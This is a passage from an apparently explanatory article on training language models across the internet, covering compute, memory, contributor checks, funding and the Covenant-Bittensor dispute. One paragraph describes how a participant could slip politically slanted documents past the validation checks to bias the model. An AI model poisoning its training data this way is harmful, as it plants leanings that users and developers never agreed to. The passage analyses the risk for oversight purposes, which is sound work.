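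Epoch AI estimated an upper limit by looking at other projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 44 times as many as Covenant-72B needed. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would be enough to build an AI datacentre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

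Pooling also wastes some of the computing, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to get the same result. The Folding@home-sized network would then be equivalent to a single cluster performing about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is three times the computing used to train Olmo 3 and roughly half that used for Apertus. Epoch AI concludes that internet training could technically reach the frontier but probably won't attract enough computing to do so this decade.

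Fine-tuners would only need to produce a parent model about as good as the open-weight models they would lose, not one that matches the frontier. Under the earlier assumption about its training data, Amazon's Ergo took about 17 times as many operations to train as Covenant-72B. Training on that scale in 80 days would take around 300 participants with eight B200 chips each. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the chips would cost about $18 million, and the efficiency lost by adding sites might double that. A well-funded company or a group of governments could pay for this. But a model can have that much pretraining and still perform poorly, as Apertus did.

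The best prospect may be to link a few large machines instead of thousands of small ones. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how one company could spread a training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build bigger datacentres first. Public institutions often can't build bigger ones. The Swiss centre and several universities could each keep their own machine and contribute some of its time, avoiding most of the efficiency loss that comes from using thousands of sites.

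### Memory and access to the weights

Every Covenant participant had to hold a complete copy of the model. Training needs far more memory than running a model, because the machine also stores a gradient and the optimiser's records for each weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter:

72 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 1.15 terabytes

Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to have at least eight B200 chips. Renting eight costs about $770 a day at the same assumed price. Participants didn't need approval to join, but few individuals could have afforded to.

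Avraham and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the model. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, each made up of some of the model's layers. Each participant holds one stage, compresses its results about a hundredfold and passes them to someone holding the next stage. The method suits larger models better, because widening the layers increases computation faster than traffic. Dividing the model also lets people join with a single consumer graphics card.

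In this design, no participant ever has the complete weights, and Avraham and colleagues want to make it impossible for anyone to extract them. The network could then charge for using the model and share the income among contributors, which would give people a reason to take part. But a model that nobody can download fails the second condition for the fine-tuning check, however many people helped to train it. Users could retrain it only if the network offered that as a service, and only on the network's terms.

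### Faulty and hostile contributors

In an open run, some participants will have broken machines, and others will try to collect payment without doing the work. Covenant therefore used a program called Gauntlet, which took a sample of the submitted differences in each round and measured whether each one improved the model's predictions on a small amount of text. Participants had to train on data assigned to them. If a submission helped more with random text than with the assigned text, its sender had probably copied someone else's work, so Gauntlet gave it a negative score. Gauntlet also scaled each contribution by the typical size so that no single large one could dominate the average.

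On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the run used the work of 16.9. About 30% of the submissions were not used. This was partly deliberate, because the spare participants could replace any that dropped out.

These checks measure only whether a submission improves predictions on the assigned text, so a participant could mix in documents that favour one political party and still pass. With 17 contributors, each has about 6% of the influence on a round. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour using documents that made up about 1% of the training text, so one persistent participant might be able to give a model a leaning that nobody else had agreed to. Publishing the intermediate checkpoints, as Covenant AI did, would help outsiders notice the change, but they would have to know what to test for.

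### Data and skilled people

Pretraining text is the smallest of these problems. INTELLECT-1 used 1 trillion tokens from a public collection of more than 6 trillion, and Ai2 has published 9 trillion. Good post-training data are scarcer, and skilled researchers are scarcer still. The Covenant-72B paper has nine authors, whereas more than 500 people work on Nvidia's Nemotron. Consilience was trained on more tokens than Covenant-72B and had over half as many parameters, but the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on general knowledge. Slow connections can't explain the difference, because both models were trained over the internet.

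The large laboratories also produce much of the knowledge that small teams use. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, and Nous planned to train its next models partly on a mathematics collection from Nvidia's Nemotron project. Methods already published would remain available if companies stopped releasing weights, but those companies might stop publishing research too.

### Who pays, and who is in charge

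INTELLECT-1 relied on computing donated by companies and individuals, including Hugging Face and Arcee. Donors may be willing to support a demonstration, but keeping a model competitive would require a comparable effort every year or so. Covenant AI paid its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues its own currency, TAO, to people who contribute computing. Payment attracts contributors who have no interest in the model, but they may leave when TAO's price falls.

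In April 2026, the month after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling the network and suspending payments to Covenant's projects. TAO fell by 15% within two hours. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Covenant AI says it will continue its training work elsewhere.

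Dozens of owners supplied the computing power, but control over the project was not spread as widely. If Dare is right, one person could cut off funding for the largest internet pretraining run of its time. Even if Steeves is right, a quarrel between two organisations reduced the value of every contributor's pay overnight.

Governments would find such a project harder to stop than a company's releases, because its machines can be in many countries. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that large training runs take place in a few datacentres, which officials can monitor. A successful internet run would weaken those proposals, including the parts meant to prevent dangerous models. But a government that wanted to end the Covenant-72B run could have started with the identifiable company behind it, or with Cloudflare, the American firm whose storage service participants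 used to exchange all their updates.
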